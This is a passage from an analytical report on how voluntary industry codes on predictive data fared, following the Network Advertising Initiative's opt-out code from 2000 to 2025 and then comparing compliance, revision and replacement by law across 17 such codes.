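In spring 1999, the FTC invited the networks to discuss self-regulation. The networks announced the NAI at an FTC workshop that November, much as the look-up companies had announced the Individual Reference Services Group at a workshop two years earlier. Privacy groups had no part in the talks until seven senators asked the FTC to include them. Some of the groups then saw a mock-up of the agreement eight days before its publication in July 2000.

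The networks made four main promises:

- They would require the websites they worked with to disclose the profiling and offer an opt-out.
- They would get a person's consent before attaching a name to browsing records they had already collected without one.
- They would not build profiles from identifiable information about sensitive medical or financial matters, sexual behaviour or orientation, or from Social Security numbers.
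- They would submit to an independent enforcement programme or, if none was available within six months, to audits with published results.

In its second *Online Profiling* report (2000), the FTC called the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) code "a solid self-regulatory scheme", but a majority of commissioners still asked Congress for a law. NAI members had over 90% of the market by revenue and advertisements served. Only legislation could bind the remaining companies, new ones and any members that left. The networks also had no contract with some of the websites where their advertisements appeared, so they could not require those sites to tell visitors about profiling.

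The proposed law would have set basic standards and let a regulator approve industry codes that met them. The FTC thought the NAI's principles would probably qualify. The code would then have become part of the law within a year or two of its adoption.

Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented. He argued that the majority could not identify the companies in the missing 10%, and feared that a call for legislation would discourage the industry from regulating itself. Congress never passed the law, which left the industry free to regulate itself as Swindle had wanted, but its self-regulation then almost disappeared.

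### How the NAI shrank to two members

The NAI had 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in 2002 and 2003. Dixon attributes the fall to the weakening threat of legislation, though the collapse of many internet companies after 2000 probably contributed. But companies also left and rejoined without apparent consequences, and the NAI kept no list of former members on its website, so Dixon had to reconstruct the membership from archived web pages.

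In 2002 the NAI created a class of associate members, which did not have to follow the principles. They outnumbered the full members in 2005 and 2006. The NAI dropped the category in 2007 without explanation. That year an industry consultant, Alan Chapell, estimated that about 10 of at least 50 behavioural advertising companies were full members, so a network could plainly do business without joining. His estimate counts companies, while the FTC's 90% measured revenue and advertisements, so comparing the two may exaggerate the decline in coverage.

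Enforcement also became harder to follow. The NAI had hired TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported 30 complaints, all about opt-out cookies. After December 2004 it stopped publishing figures on opt-out complaints and gave only the total number of resolved issues. It did this until August 2006, then stopped reporting separately on the NAI. TRUSTe was itself an associate member of the NAI in 2005, which made it poorly suited to judge complaints independently.

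### Testing the opt-out page in 2007

Dixon's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, tested the NAI's opt-out page on different computers, browsers, operating systems and internet connections. The page had a checkbox for each network, and ticking it should have placed that network's opt-out cookie on the computer. The page also showed which attempts had worked.

More than half of the opt-outs failed on some standard combinations of browser and operating system, even with the browser set to accept every cookie. In one run, Firefox and Internet Explorer on Windows and Safari on a Mac accepted only some of the cookies. Another run, with Firefox on a Mac, worked. Firewalls and other settings affected the results so much that Dixon could not give an overall failure rate. The tests show that the opt-out page was unreliable on ordinary computers, but not what share of the public it failed for.

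The NAI's own evidence supports the basic finding. In October 2007, the NAI told the FTC that consumers raised problems with the opt-out more often than any other issue, though it said staff solved the vast majority of them. It also estimated that the opt-out page had received 1,003,750 visits in 2006. Nobody outside the industry knew how many of those visitors had managed to opt out.

The ability to opt out was the main thing the NAI offered the public, and its members left a faulty tool in place for people who tried to do so. This evidence does not prove that any network ignored an opt-out it had received.

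### Why did the definitions fall behind?

The NAI wrote its 2000 principles on the assumption that people went online through a web browser on a computer and that networks tracked them with ordinary cookies. By 2007 networks could also store a tracking number in a separate file through Adobe's Flash software, which by one estimate was on 98% of computers, or in the browser's cache, where it keeps copies of web pages. The NAI's opt-out covered neither these methods nor the advertisements that networks had by then started to place on mobile phones.

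Dixon did not know whether any NAI member used Flash cookies, so this was a gap in the code and not a proven breach. But a member that used them to track people who had opted out would not have broken the agreement.

The definition of personal information caused a similar problem. The NAI limited the term to data used to identify, contact or locate a person, such as a name or email address. The ban on sensitive profiles covered only that kind of data, so a network could still record that the user of browser number 48213 kept reading about diabetes, and show that user the same advertisements it would have shown a diabetic it knew by name. Dixon wanted the term to include any set of behaviour that a company could consistently connect to one person, even without a name.

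The NAI left its principles unchanged for seven years. The principles described particular tools, so they needed updating whenever the tools changed. But only the NAI could update them, and its members gained from every method the principles left out. TruEffect, an ad delivery company, told the FTC in October 2007 that the principles probably needed another look.

### How the NAI revised its code

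The NAI revised the principles in 2008, a year after the FTC had returned to the subject with another workshop.

| Date | Change to the NAI's rules | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | First principles | Start |
| 2002 | Associate members need not comply | Loosened |
| 2007 | Associate category ends | Tightened |
| 2008 | Rules cover any method of collecting data across websites; sensitive data needs consent | Mostly tightened |
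| 2013 | Revised code, and a first code for mobile apps | Tightened |
| 2020 | No behavioural advertising to under-16s | Tightened |
| February 2025 | General principles replace the code; members owe an opt-out only where the law requires it | Loosened |

*Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, compares the NAI's 2008 code with guidelines from the FTC and others. According to the paper, the code now covered "any process" for sorting people by interest using data from websites with different owners. A Flash cookie therefore fell under the same rules as an ordinary one. But the definition still referred to web domains, so it did not cover phone apps. The NAI dealt with those in a separate code in 2013.

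Members now needed consent to use sensitive information for behavioural advertising, even if they did not know the person's name. The definition of sensitive information included precise information about health, and specifically mentioned genetic information and family medical history. The new rule was stricter for people known only by a browser number but looser for named people, because networks could now use their sensitive information with consent.

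The code also separated behavioural advertising from "ad delivery and reporting", which included recording page views to count advertisements or compile statistics. It gave people no right to opt out of ad delivery and reporting, so a network could honour an opt-out and still keep a numbered cookie on the person's computer. CDT considered the industry's rules necessary but not enough without a law.

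### Did the AdChoices notices appear?

In 2009 the largest advertising trade groups formed the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) under pressure from the FTC. Its principles added a promise that pages with behavioural advertising would carry a link about it. The industry chose a small icon for the link, usually with the word "AdChoices". The DAA launched the programme in October 2010.

Komanduri, Shay and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested compliance with the notice requirement five months later in *AdChoices?* (2011). They visited the 100 most popular American websites and opened four pages on each. On 164 of these pages, NAI members were collecting data and there were advertisements unrelated to the page's content. They found the required notice on 57 of those pages (35%). Only 29 pages had a notice beside every advertisement, and 12 had only one link at the bottom.

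The test was seriously limited because nobody can tell by looking at an advertisement whether a network chose it from a profile. Compliance could have been perfect if only the 57 pages with a notice had behavioural advertising, but industry figures suggested that about 80% of online advertisements involved some behavioural targeting. If 80% of the 164 pages needed a notice, about 131 should have had one, and at most 44% of those did. Some in the industry defined behavioural advertising more narrowly, which would raise the estimated compliance rate.

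*Tracking the Trackers* (Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, 2011), a Stanford study from that August, covered more websites. It found 627 advertisements from outside networks on the home pages of 500 leading websites, and only 62 of them (9.9%) had the icon. This figure is lower than Carnegie Mellon's partly because Stanford counted individual advertisements, while Carnegie Mellon passed any page with at least one notice.

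The two groups read the DAA's rules differently. Komanduri and colleagues thought the notice had to be on the page where a network collected or used the data. Hernandez and colleagues thought a link in the website's privacy policy could be enough, so they used their result to question the industry's public claims rather than to test compliance. Companies had said that most outside advertisements were behavioural and that the largest networks had adopted the icon. The icon appeared on a tenth of advertisements, so these claims could not both be true.

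The Carnegie Mellon study also checked the privacy policies of all 66 NAI members. Only one met the requirement to mention the DAA's principles, but 55 (83%) met all the other disclosure requirements. Most of the other 11 did not say how long they kept data. Networks were much better at making disclosures on their own websites than at getting notices onto other companies' sites.

The NAI's opt-out page had improved since 2007. In February 2011 it placed every opt-out cookie successfully, while the DAA's newer page failed for one company in each of the three browsers tested. Some cookies also expired before the intended minimum of five years. One AOL network's cookie lasted 88 years if a person opted out of that network alone, but only two years if they opted out of every member at once. The researchers suspected that a second AOL company's opt-out was overwriting the first. That looks more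 like carelessness than an attempt to keep tracking people.

An opt-out also covered only the companies that were members when the user opted out. The NAI gained six members in three months around the time of the study, and anyone who had already opted out would have had to return to the page to opt out of those six.

### Did opting out stop the tracking?

In July 2011 Mayer, the Stanford researcher who also worked on the AdChoices study, published results from software that recorded how cookies changed after a person opted out. Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt-Out* reports that he examined 75 NAI members and found advertisements or other tracking content from 64. According to Consumer Watchdog, 33 of those 64 left tracking cookies in place after the opt-out.

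Leaving the cookies in place was not a breach for most of the 33, because the code required members only to stop targeting. But at least eight companies had promised in their own privacy policies to stop tracking too, and they still left the cookies. MediaPost's *Ad Networks Continue Tracking Users Who Opt Out* names 24/7 Real Media and Audience Science among them. Audience Science was the only company in the Carnegie Mellon study that said it followed the DAA's principles.

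Mayer described his findings as preliminary and his software as experimental. A leftover cookie also shows only that a network could still recognise the browser. Checking whether the network added to the user's profile would have required access to its servers. The study is therefore strong evidence that the opt-out was narrow, and reasonable evidence that several companies broke their own promises.

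In a 2010 study that Komanduri and colleagues cite, only 11% of participants could work out what the NAI's opt-out page did. NAI members also defined opting out differently, so the protection it gave could vary considerably between networks. Of the 58 members that gave a definition, 22 said they would collect no data or stop tracking, while 31 promised only to stop showing targeted advertisements.

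### What the NAI found when it checked its members

The NAI's staff reviewed members each year and published the results. In their report for 2010, they found that the vast majority of the 34 companies that were members at the start of that year had met their obligations. They also disclosed opt-outs that had failed, members that had not followed the rules on methods other than cookies, and one member that had used sensitive health information to target people without consent. One company had left the NAI.

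These admissions make the report more believable than a bare assurance. The staff could also ask about internal practices that the university researchers could not see. But the NAI depended on the companies it was judging, both for membership and for much of its information.

Later reports were more favourable. Inside Privacy's *Report Finds Advertising Companies Comply with Self-Regulatory Standards* describes one covering a period when the NAI had more than 80 members. That report found a high degree of compliance, including with a ban on using the data for insurance or employment decisions. The NAI's 2014 report, on 88 companies, reached a similar conclusion. Outside researchers could not easily have tested the ban on insurance uses, because an applicant could not know that an insurer had bought their browsing profile.

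Membership had risen from 34 in January 2010 to 66 in February 2011. During those 13 months the DAA launched its programme and the FTC called for a universal way to refuse tracking. The timing suggests that companies joined because regulation looked likely again.

In early 2015 Mayer discovered that the advertising company Turn was tracking people with a code that Verizon added to its customers' mobile traffic. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Turn's cookies came back after people deleted them, even if they had followed the recommended steps for opting out. Turn said it would suspend the practice. The NAI's guidance on tracking "beyond cookies" is dated April 2017, ten years after Dixon described similar techniques.

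### From Do Not Track to a signal with legal force

The FTC's proposal in December 2010 led browser makers to offer a setting called Do Not Track. Once a person switched it on, the browser sent every website a short message asking it not to track them. This avoided most of the problems with opt-out cookies, because the setting remained when someone cleared their cookies and the message reached even companies that had only just joined the NAI.

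But nobody had to obey the Do Not Track setting. In his 2011 test, Mayer found at least two NAI members, BlueKai and Media6Degrees, taking steps to respect it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, spent years trying to agree on what a website should do when it received a Do Not Track message. The consortium closed the project in January 2019.

By then California had passed the first of a new group of state privacy laws in 2018. Twenty states now have comprehensive privacy laws in force, according to the NAI's annual report for 2025 (NAI, 2026). Many of these laws give people the right to refuse targeted advertising or the sale of their data. In more than a dozen states, people can do this with a browser signal such as the Global Privacy Control.

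The new signal is technically very similar to Do Not Track, but companies can face penalties for ignoring it. California's rules also address the old gap between targeting and tracking. A business must treat the signal as a request to stop selling or sharing the person's data and apply it to any profile connected with the browser, even an unnamed one. If Joe used the signal, the sporting goods site could no longer sell USAad the record of his visit, or share it, for this kind of advertising.

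Companies have not always complied. In 2025 California's privacy agency penalised the retailer Tractor Supply for failing to honour opt-out signals and for not explaining how it would handle them. The state's attorney general brought a case against Disney, which had applied people's opt-outs only to the service and device they were using, even when they were logged in to a Disney account. Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million. The agency also acted against Honda for making it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it, and against Ford for making people confirm an email address before it would process their opt-out.

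These faults resemble the ones that researchers found in the NAI's opt-out years earlier. The main change is that California's officials can demand records and impose penalties, whereas Dixon could only publish her results and hope that the NAI would repair its page. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that appeared to ignore the signal.

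### Europe's consent framework

European law, by contrast, requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, before it uses any personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade body, published its Transparency and Consent Framework in April 2018 to help companies comply.

The framework is the system behind many of Europe's cookie banners. When Joe opens a website, the banner asks which uses of his data he accepts and from which companies. Software turns his answers into a string of characters, and the website sends the string with each request for an advertisement. Participating companies must read the string and do only what it allows.

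In February 2022 Belgium's data protection authority ruled that the framework broke the regulation and fined IAB Europe €250,000. The authority held the trade body partly responsible for the data passing through the system. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it only set standards for others. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the string counts as personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an internet address, and that IAB Europe could share responsibility for how companies recorded people's choices.

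In May 2025, the Belgian appeal court annulled the regulator's decision on procedural grounds but agreed with much of its reasoning and kept the fine. The court found IAB Europe jointly responsible for the consent string, but not for what companies did with people's data later in advertising auctions.

IAB Europe had tightened the framework while the case was pending. From 2023, participating companies had to get consent before building advertising profiles. Previously, they could rely on their own "legitimate interest", which let them proceed unless a person objected. The framework remains in use, but companies now use it mainly to meet a legal duty. The courts have made clear that a trade body can be liable for the design of its own code.

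### Why the NAI gave up its code

The NAI published its replacement, the *Network Advertising Initiative Principles & Self-Regulatory Framework* (2024), in December 2024, and it took effect on 1 February 2025. It has five short principles, on transparency, choice, data governance, sensitive data and accountability. The principles are binding, but the detailed guidance that accompanies them is not. The NAI left most terms undefined so that each would have the meaning given in the relevant state's law.

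MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead* quotes the NAI's chief executive, Leigh Freund, as saying "We didn't want to be a 51st state law." Members already had to follow many state laws with different definitions, and the code's own definitions added to the work. *Inside NAI's new Self-Regulatory Framework*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that Freund considered the new yearly reviews no less rigorous than the old ones.

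The argument is reasonable for states with strong laws, but the code had also covered people in every other state.

| Subject | Under the old code | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of behavioural advertising | Every member had to offer it | Members must offer it only where the law requires |
| Sensitive data | Consent needed | Consent needed "as required by applicable laws" |
| Under-16s | No behavioural advertising | No separate age limit in the principles |
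| Insurance and employment decisions | Members could not use the data | Not mentioned in the principles; non-binding guidance from 2020 remains |
| Review by NAI staff | Yearly | Yearly |

When the NAI made the change, 19 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws. According to MediaPost, some of these laws, including those in Tennessee, Iowa and Indiana, do not appear to let people refuse targeting based on data that a company keeps separate from their identity. In those states, a network that tracks someone's browser only by an ID number may therefore not have to offer that person an opt-out under either the law or the NAI's principles.

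In practice, many people can still opt out. The NAI found in its latest reviews that many members already let all American consumers do so, partly because one rule for everybody is simpler than rules that vary by state. But a member can now withdraw that option in some states without breaking any promise to the NAI.

The NAI also closed its own opt-out tools on 15 September 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-Out Tools* (2025) explains that state laws now require broader opt-outs than the old tools offered. The NAI released a browser extension that sends the Global Privacy Control signal, and it directs people to the DAA's AdChoices tools for the industry's own opt-out.

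One voluntary standard still goes further than a general duty to obey the law. Companies that sign the NAI's precise-location rules promise not to use, sell or transfer information about people's visits to sensitive places. They also promise not to supply location data for law enforcement or national security unless the law compels them to. The NAI introduced these rules in 2022 and revised them in 2024. Its members can choose whether to sign.

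By May 2026 the NAI had 74 members and had completed more than 70 reviews under the new framework. Its staff now use some of the methods that outsiders once used on them. They sent test requests to members' opt-out pages, emailed their privacy inboxes, and visited their websites with the browser signal switched on. The NAI reports that members generally responded promptly and well, but it also found broken links, missing confirmations, and cookies labelled "necessary" that appeared to serve advertising. Some privacy-choice pages failed to load properly for visitors using common privacy tools, which could make opting out hardest for the people most determined to avoid tracking.

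## How often were the codes honoured, revised or replaced?

Outside evidence shows breaches of four of the 17 codes in the table below, and compliance with one. Laws have replaced seven codes and partly absorbed an eighth, typically after seven or eight years. For most of the others, the evidence is too limited to say whether firms complied.

The table covers limits that groups of firms published on predictive information. It leaves out Credit Data's rules, which were one company's policy, and the payday lenders' charter, which dealt with how firms lent rather than what they knew about people. It also leaves out countries such as Finland, where insurers chose not to ask for genetic results.

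| Code | Start | Revisions | Strongest compliance evidence | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: insurers' first code | 1998 | 1 tightening | Insurers admitted to MPs that they used unapproved tests | Superseded by the 2001 moratorium |
| Britain: moratorium, later the Code | 2001 | At least 4: 2 extensions, 1 tightening, 1 clarification | Insurers' own figures | In force |
| Australia: life insurers | 2019 | 2 tightenings | Reported breaches, no company named | Replaced by statute, 2026 |
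| Germany: insurers | 2001 | 1 extension | None cited | Replaced by statute, 2010 |
| Netherlands: insurers | 1990 | None reported | None cited | Replaced by statute, 1998 |
| France: insurers | 1994 | None reported | None cited | Replaced by statute, 2002 |
| Sweden: insurers and government | 1999 | None reported | None cited | Replaced by statute, 2006 |
| Canada: insurers | 2017 | None | Never took effect | Replaced by statute, 2017 |
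| Singapore: insurers and government | 2021 | At least 1, direction unclear | None cited | In force |
| US credit bureaus' guidelines | 1969 | None reported | CBS test: 10 of 20 bureaus failed | Replaced by statute, 1971 |
| US look-up services (IRSG) | 1997 | None reported | Members' own reviews | Closed, 2001 |
| British lenders' reciprocity rules | By 2023 | None reported | Trade body's own account | In force; regulator has proposed binding rules |
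| US bureaus' medical debt promise | 2022 | None | Regulator's sample: largely honoured | In force |
| US advertising networks (NAI) | 2000 | 6: 4 tightenings, 2 loosenings | University check: 11 of 66 members missed a required disclosure | In force, partly absorbed into state law |
| US AdChoices programme | 2010 | None reported | University test: notices on 35% of pages | In force |
| Europe's consent framework | 2018 | At least 1 tightening | Rulings on its design, not on members' conduct | In force |
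| NAI location rules | 2022 | 1, direction unclear | None cited | In force |

### What the counts show

The four codes with proven breaches are the British insurers' first code, the American bureaus' guidelines, the NAI code and AdChoices. The British insurers' breach counts as outside evidence because it emerged in a parliamentary inquiry. The only evidence of compliance with three other codes, the British moratorium, the lenders' reciprocity rules and the IRSG principles, comes from the industries themselves. Gellman and Dixon found signs on the IRSG's website that some members had undergone their yearly reviews, but the site did not publish the reports.

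Firms are known to have broken four of the 17 codes, or 24%. But outside evidence is clear for only five codes, and firms broke four of those, or 80%. The evidence doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth, because 11 of the 16 codes that took effect have no clear verdict. The share of those 16 that firms broke could be anywhere from 25%, if they kept all 11, to 94%, if they broke all 11.

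Revisions mostly made the codes stricter. Leaving aside extensions and clarifications, 11 revisions had a clear direction, of which nine tightened a code and two loosened one. Both loosenings were the NAI's, and the 2025 one removed more than the count suggests. A code can also weaken without being revised, as Britain's has through inflation.

Laws replaced or absorbed eight of the codes after 0, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 25 years (median 7.5). Only two of the eight had a proven breach.

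That median covers only codes that a law replaced. Sixteen codes have a known start, and 14 of them got past their second year without a law replacing them. Five of the 14 ended in other ways or are less than seven years old, which leaves nine. Laws replaced two of the nine after seven years, and two of the remaining seven after eight. The estimated chance that a code goes more than eight years without a law replacing it is therefore 14/16 × 7/9 × 5/7, or 49%. Including the other codes raises the median only from 7.5 years to eight, though one more long-lived code would raise it to nine.

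### How much depends on the coding?

| Coding choice | Codes | Breach shown | Industry's word only | Replaced or absorbed | Median years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 17 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Britain's two codes count as one | 16 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Australia's reported breaches count as shown | 17 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| A law replaced the IRSG principles | 17 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| The NAI code is still purely voluntary | 17 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
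| Canada's unused promise left out | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Genetics codes only | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Credit and advertising codes only | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13.5 |

British insurers broke their first code within three years but have apparently kept the second for 25. Merging the two barely changes the totals, but it would make the British record look like a single code that insurers broke and that is still in force after 28 years. Counting them separately seems better, because the 2001 moratorium banned most of what the first code had allowed.

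The IRSG is harder to classify. The group said it was closing because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act had made its principles unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive, because the look-up services were not financial institutions under the Act and Congress had passed it almost two years earlier. Their judgement is slightly too harsh, since the Act did affect the members' supply of data. But it replaced only some of the members' promises, so the table records a closure rather than a replacement.

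Gellman and Dixon also treat the NAI of 1999–2007 as a separate programme that failed. They found no evidence that the audits its principles required took place. Counting that programme separately would give 18 codes, five of them with breaches if missing audits count as a breach. However, Gellman and Dixon count the disappearance of a self-regulatory body as a failure even without a breach. If the same test applied to codes, the Dutch, French, German and Swedish moratoria would be failures, although nobody has shown that insurers there broke a promise.

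The figures change most when genetics is separated from credit and advertising. Laws replaced six of the nine genetics codes, but replaced or absorbed only two of the eight codes in credit and advertising. There was one proven breach in genetics and three in credit and advertising. The combined figures therefore describe neither group well. The genetics codes are also not fully independent cases, because governments and insurers looked at what other countries had done.

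### Breaches and promises that left no record

The 80% figure probably overstates how often firms break codes, because scandals leave a public record and journalists have little reason to report compliance.

Suppose firms break ten of 40 codes and keep the rest. Outsiders publish evidence on six of the broken codes but only three of the kept ones. Anyone who relies on the published evidence will find that firms broke six of nine codes, or 67%, when the true share is 25%.

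Breaches can go unrecorded too. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a list of promises and following each one to its deadline. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, did this for 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They found that 633 companies (61%) met their target, 88 (8%) missed it, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on it without disclosing the outcome. The airline Finnair's 2020 target, for example, disappeared from its reports, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

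The news media covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had already admitted missing their targets. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared. A count based on news reports would therefore have missed nearly all the failures and included only companies that were unusually honest about theirs.

The missing outcomes also change the failure rate. Among companies with a known result, 12% failed. Jiang and colleagues used emissions data to check the targets that had no known result and set an absolute cut in emissions, and found that 63% would have been missed. If that share held for all 320 companies without a known result, about 290 of the 1,041 companies failed, or 28%.

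Neither rate applies to codes on predictive information. Each company chose its own emissions target, with a number and a date, and reported its own emissions. A promise to ignore a genetic test, by contrast, has no deadline for reporting results.

The way the 17 codes were found probably inflates the number that were replaced by laws. Most of the foreign genetics codes appear in surveys that Australian officials and researchers made while considering a law of their own. Such surveys tend to look for countries with statutes and then mention what came before, so they could easily miss a moratorium that lapsed quietly in a country without a statute.

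The table omits codes that never formed, such as Do Not Track, on which years of talks ended in 2019 without an agreed standard. Jennifer Nash studied American trade associations' environmental codes and found that these had emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered unsafe. If the same is true of predictive information, the table describes industries that already had poor reputations, and is little guide to what a trusted industry would do.

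### Do larger samples agree?

The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, searched the web for voluntary schemes in any industry and found enough information to score 161 of them. RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015) scores each scheme on whether it met its targets, whether the targets were ambitious, and how much of the industry took part. A scheme scored low on meeting targets if it met no more than half of them, or if no more than half of its members complied. A high score required more than 75%.

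The review uses three measures because a scheme can do well on one and still achieve little. In its example, the government wants an industry to cut pollution by 20%. Half the firms join a scheme with that target, and 80% of those firms meet it. If the other firms make no cuts, pollution falls by only 8% (0.5 × 0.8 × 20%).

| Measure | Share of the 161 schemes assessed | Low scores among those assessed |
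|---|---|---|
| Met its targets | 91% | 64% |
| Ambition of targets | 30% | 78% |
| Industry participation | 52% | 57% |
| At least one of the three | 100% | 82% |

A British agreement to put health information on alcoholic drinks was among those that scored low. The government expected half of all labels to carry five agreed items by the end of 2008. Independent monitors found all five on 8% of labels in April 2009.

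The RSPB's threshold is very different from the one used for the 17 codes, so the 64% should not be read as an estimate of how many codes firms fail to honour. The table counts a code as breached if a single breach was proven. By the RSPB's standard, the NAI's disclosure rules would score high, because 83% of members met them, and the bureaus' guidelines would score low, because half the bureaus that CBS tested failed.

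The schemes also differ from those in the table. About two-thirds dealt with the environment, and none was a genetics, credit bureau or behavioural advertising code. The remaining third, which included advertising and health schemes, may be a closer match. Of those assessed on targets, 88% scored low, compared with 53% of the environmental schemes. The RSPB sometimes relied on industries' own reports and did not formally assess the quality of its sources. It also favours environmental regulation, although it published every scheme's scores.

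The RSPB's list includes Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, which has been studied much more closely. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but members assessed their own compliance, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using official emissions reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal yearly emissions for a facility of a given size and type, and measured how far each facility was above or below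 that level.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or facilities. The evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed their improvement.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Without this comparison, the association could have pointed to a large improvement after adopting its code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped indirectly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

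This study gives no compliance rate to compare with the 17 codes. Responsible Care required certain practices but set no level of emissions, so a company could follow every rule and still pollute as much as before. A telephone test by PIRG (1998), a network of American campaign groups, came closer to checking members' conduct. Callers tried to ask seven basic questions at 187 member facilities, and at 72 (39%) they could not reach anyone to answer. The programme added outside certification in 2002. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, cites a federal report that credited the research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

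Ukie, the trade body for the UK games industry, published 11 principles in July 2023 on loot boxes, which are random rewards that players buy in video games. Companies had a year to comply. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) measured compliance directly. It examined the 100 highest-earning iPhone games before and after the deadline, with each game played for an hour. Among the games with loot boxes, none sought explicit parental consent before letting under-18s buy them, 23.5% disclosed that they contained loot boxes, and 8.6% consistently gave the odds of each reward. The researchers sent evidence of breaches to Ukie and Apple in June 2024, but every game that broke the rules before the deadline was still breaking them months later.

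These rates are low even though earlier studies had pushed the companies behind some of the same games to comply. But Xiao and Lund could test only three of the 11 principles, and those three required companies to add warnings and checks that might reduce sales. By contrast, most of the genetics codes required insurers to leave out a question that few applicants could have answered anyway.

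## Why did some codes hold while others failed?

Firms mostly kept codes that cost them little, or whose breaches outsiders could see and make costly. The threat of a law often explains why an industry adopted a code, but it does not reliably predict whether firms obeyed it. Wide coverage did more to prevent legislation than to make firms comply. These conclusions rest on few cases, since clear outside evidence of compliance or breach exists for only five of the 17 codes.

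### When does it pay to keep a promise?

In a simple model, a firm compares what it would gain by breaking a code (G) with the penalty it would face if caught (F), multiplied by the chance of detection (p). It keeps the code when

G < p × F.

Suppose an insurer could make £2 million by using information it has promised to ignore, but would lose £15 million in fines, customers and legal costs if anyone found out. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is £1.5 million, so breaking the code earns the insurer £500,000 on average. Breaking it becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds about 13% (2 divided by 15), and at 20% the insurer would lose £1 million on average.

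A code needs both detection and punishment to deter breaches. A firm loses nothing from a visible breach if nobody acts on it, and even a huge fine won't deter a firm that is sure it will never be caught.

The firm also acts on what it believes the information is worth. If the insurer wrongly thinks it would gain £4 million, it will break the code even when the chance of detection is 20%, although complying would have been more profitable.

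### Was the information worth little?

This explanation fits the British moratorium, because ignoring genetic results hardly affected insurers' prices. It probably also fits the American bureaus' removal of medical debts.

But the same British insurers had used unapproved tests before 2001, when genetic results were worth just as little to them. Thomas attributes the industry's early position mainly to panic among its own experts. In 1996 an actuary warned a large audience of colleagues that a salesman could sign up the residents of hospices if insurers lost access to genetic history. Thomas also considers whether insurers knowingly exaggerated the danger to influence policy, but he thinks they were less calculating than that.

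Insurers had also overreacted to AIDS in the late 1980s, when many refused to sell life insurance to gay men. The ABI did not tell its members to stop asking about sexuality until October 2004. Firms will therefore reliably keep a promise to ignore information of little value only once they realise that it has little value. For genetic tests, that took several years of actuarial research.

British lenders' rules ban them from using shared records to find customers, and the industry says they comply. A list of a competitor's most reliable borrowers would be worth a lot to any bank, so if the industry is right, this suggests that a code can also hold when the information is valuable.

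### Could outsiders see a breach?

The medical debt promise is the clearest case of visibility helping a code hold, because patients and the CFPB could check credit reports themselves. Britain's loot box rules are a counterexample, because games companies kept breaking them after researchers reported the breaches. In the model's terms, breaches were almost certain to be detected, but the penalty was close to zero.

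British insurers also seem to have kept their promise about genetic results after 2001, even though outsiders could barely check. An applicant can read the questions on an insurance form but can't watch the underwriter set the price. The ABI acknowledged in 2004 that underwriters had occasionally used people's occupations, and whether they were buying a house with someone else, to guess at their risk of HIV. Insurers could have used genetic results just as discreetly, and their apparent restraint makes sense if they had little to gain. If the insurer in the example stood to gain £100,000 instead of £2 million, a 1% chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

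### Could other firms punish it?

British lenders can cut off a competitor that misuses shared data, but the evidence that this works comes from the industry itself. Enforcement is better documented in the American nuclear power industry, whose self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The other companies did not need to punish the plant themselves because they could call in a regulator with the power to do so.

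Most trade associations are in a weaker position. The American chemical industry's association could expel a company that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limits the penalties rival firms can agree to impose on each other. Associations also depend on their members' fees, and a member under pressure can leave. Nash says in *Industry Codes of Practice* that some chemical companies reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to improve.

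The look-up companies' group had a written penalty, but enforcing it would have meant the credit bureaus punishing their own customers. The medical debt promise, by contrast, held without any penalty from other firms.

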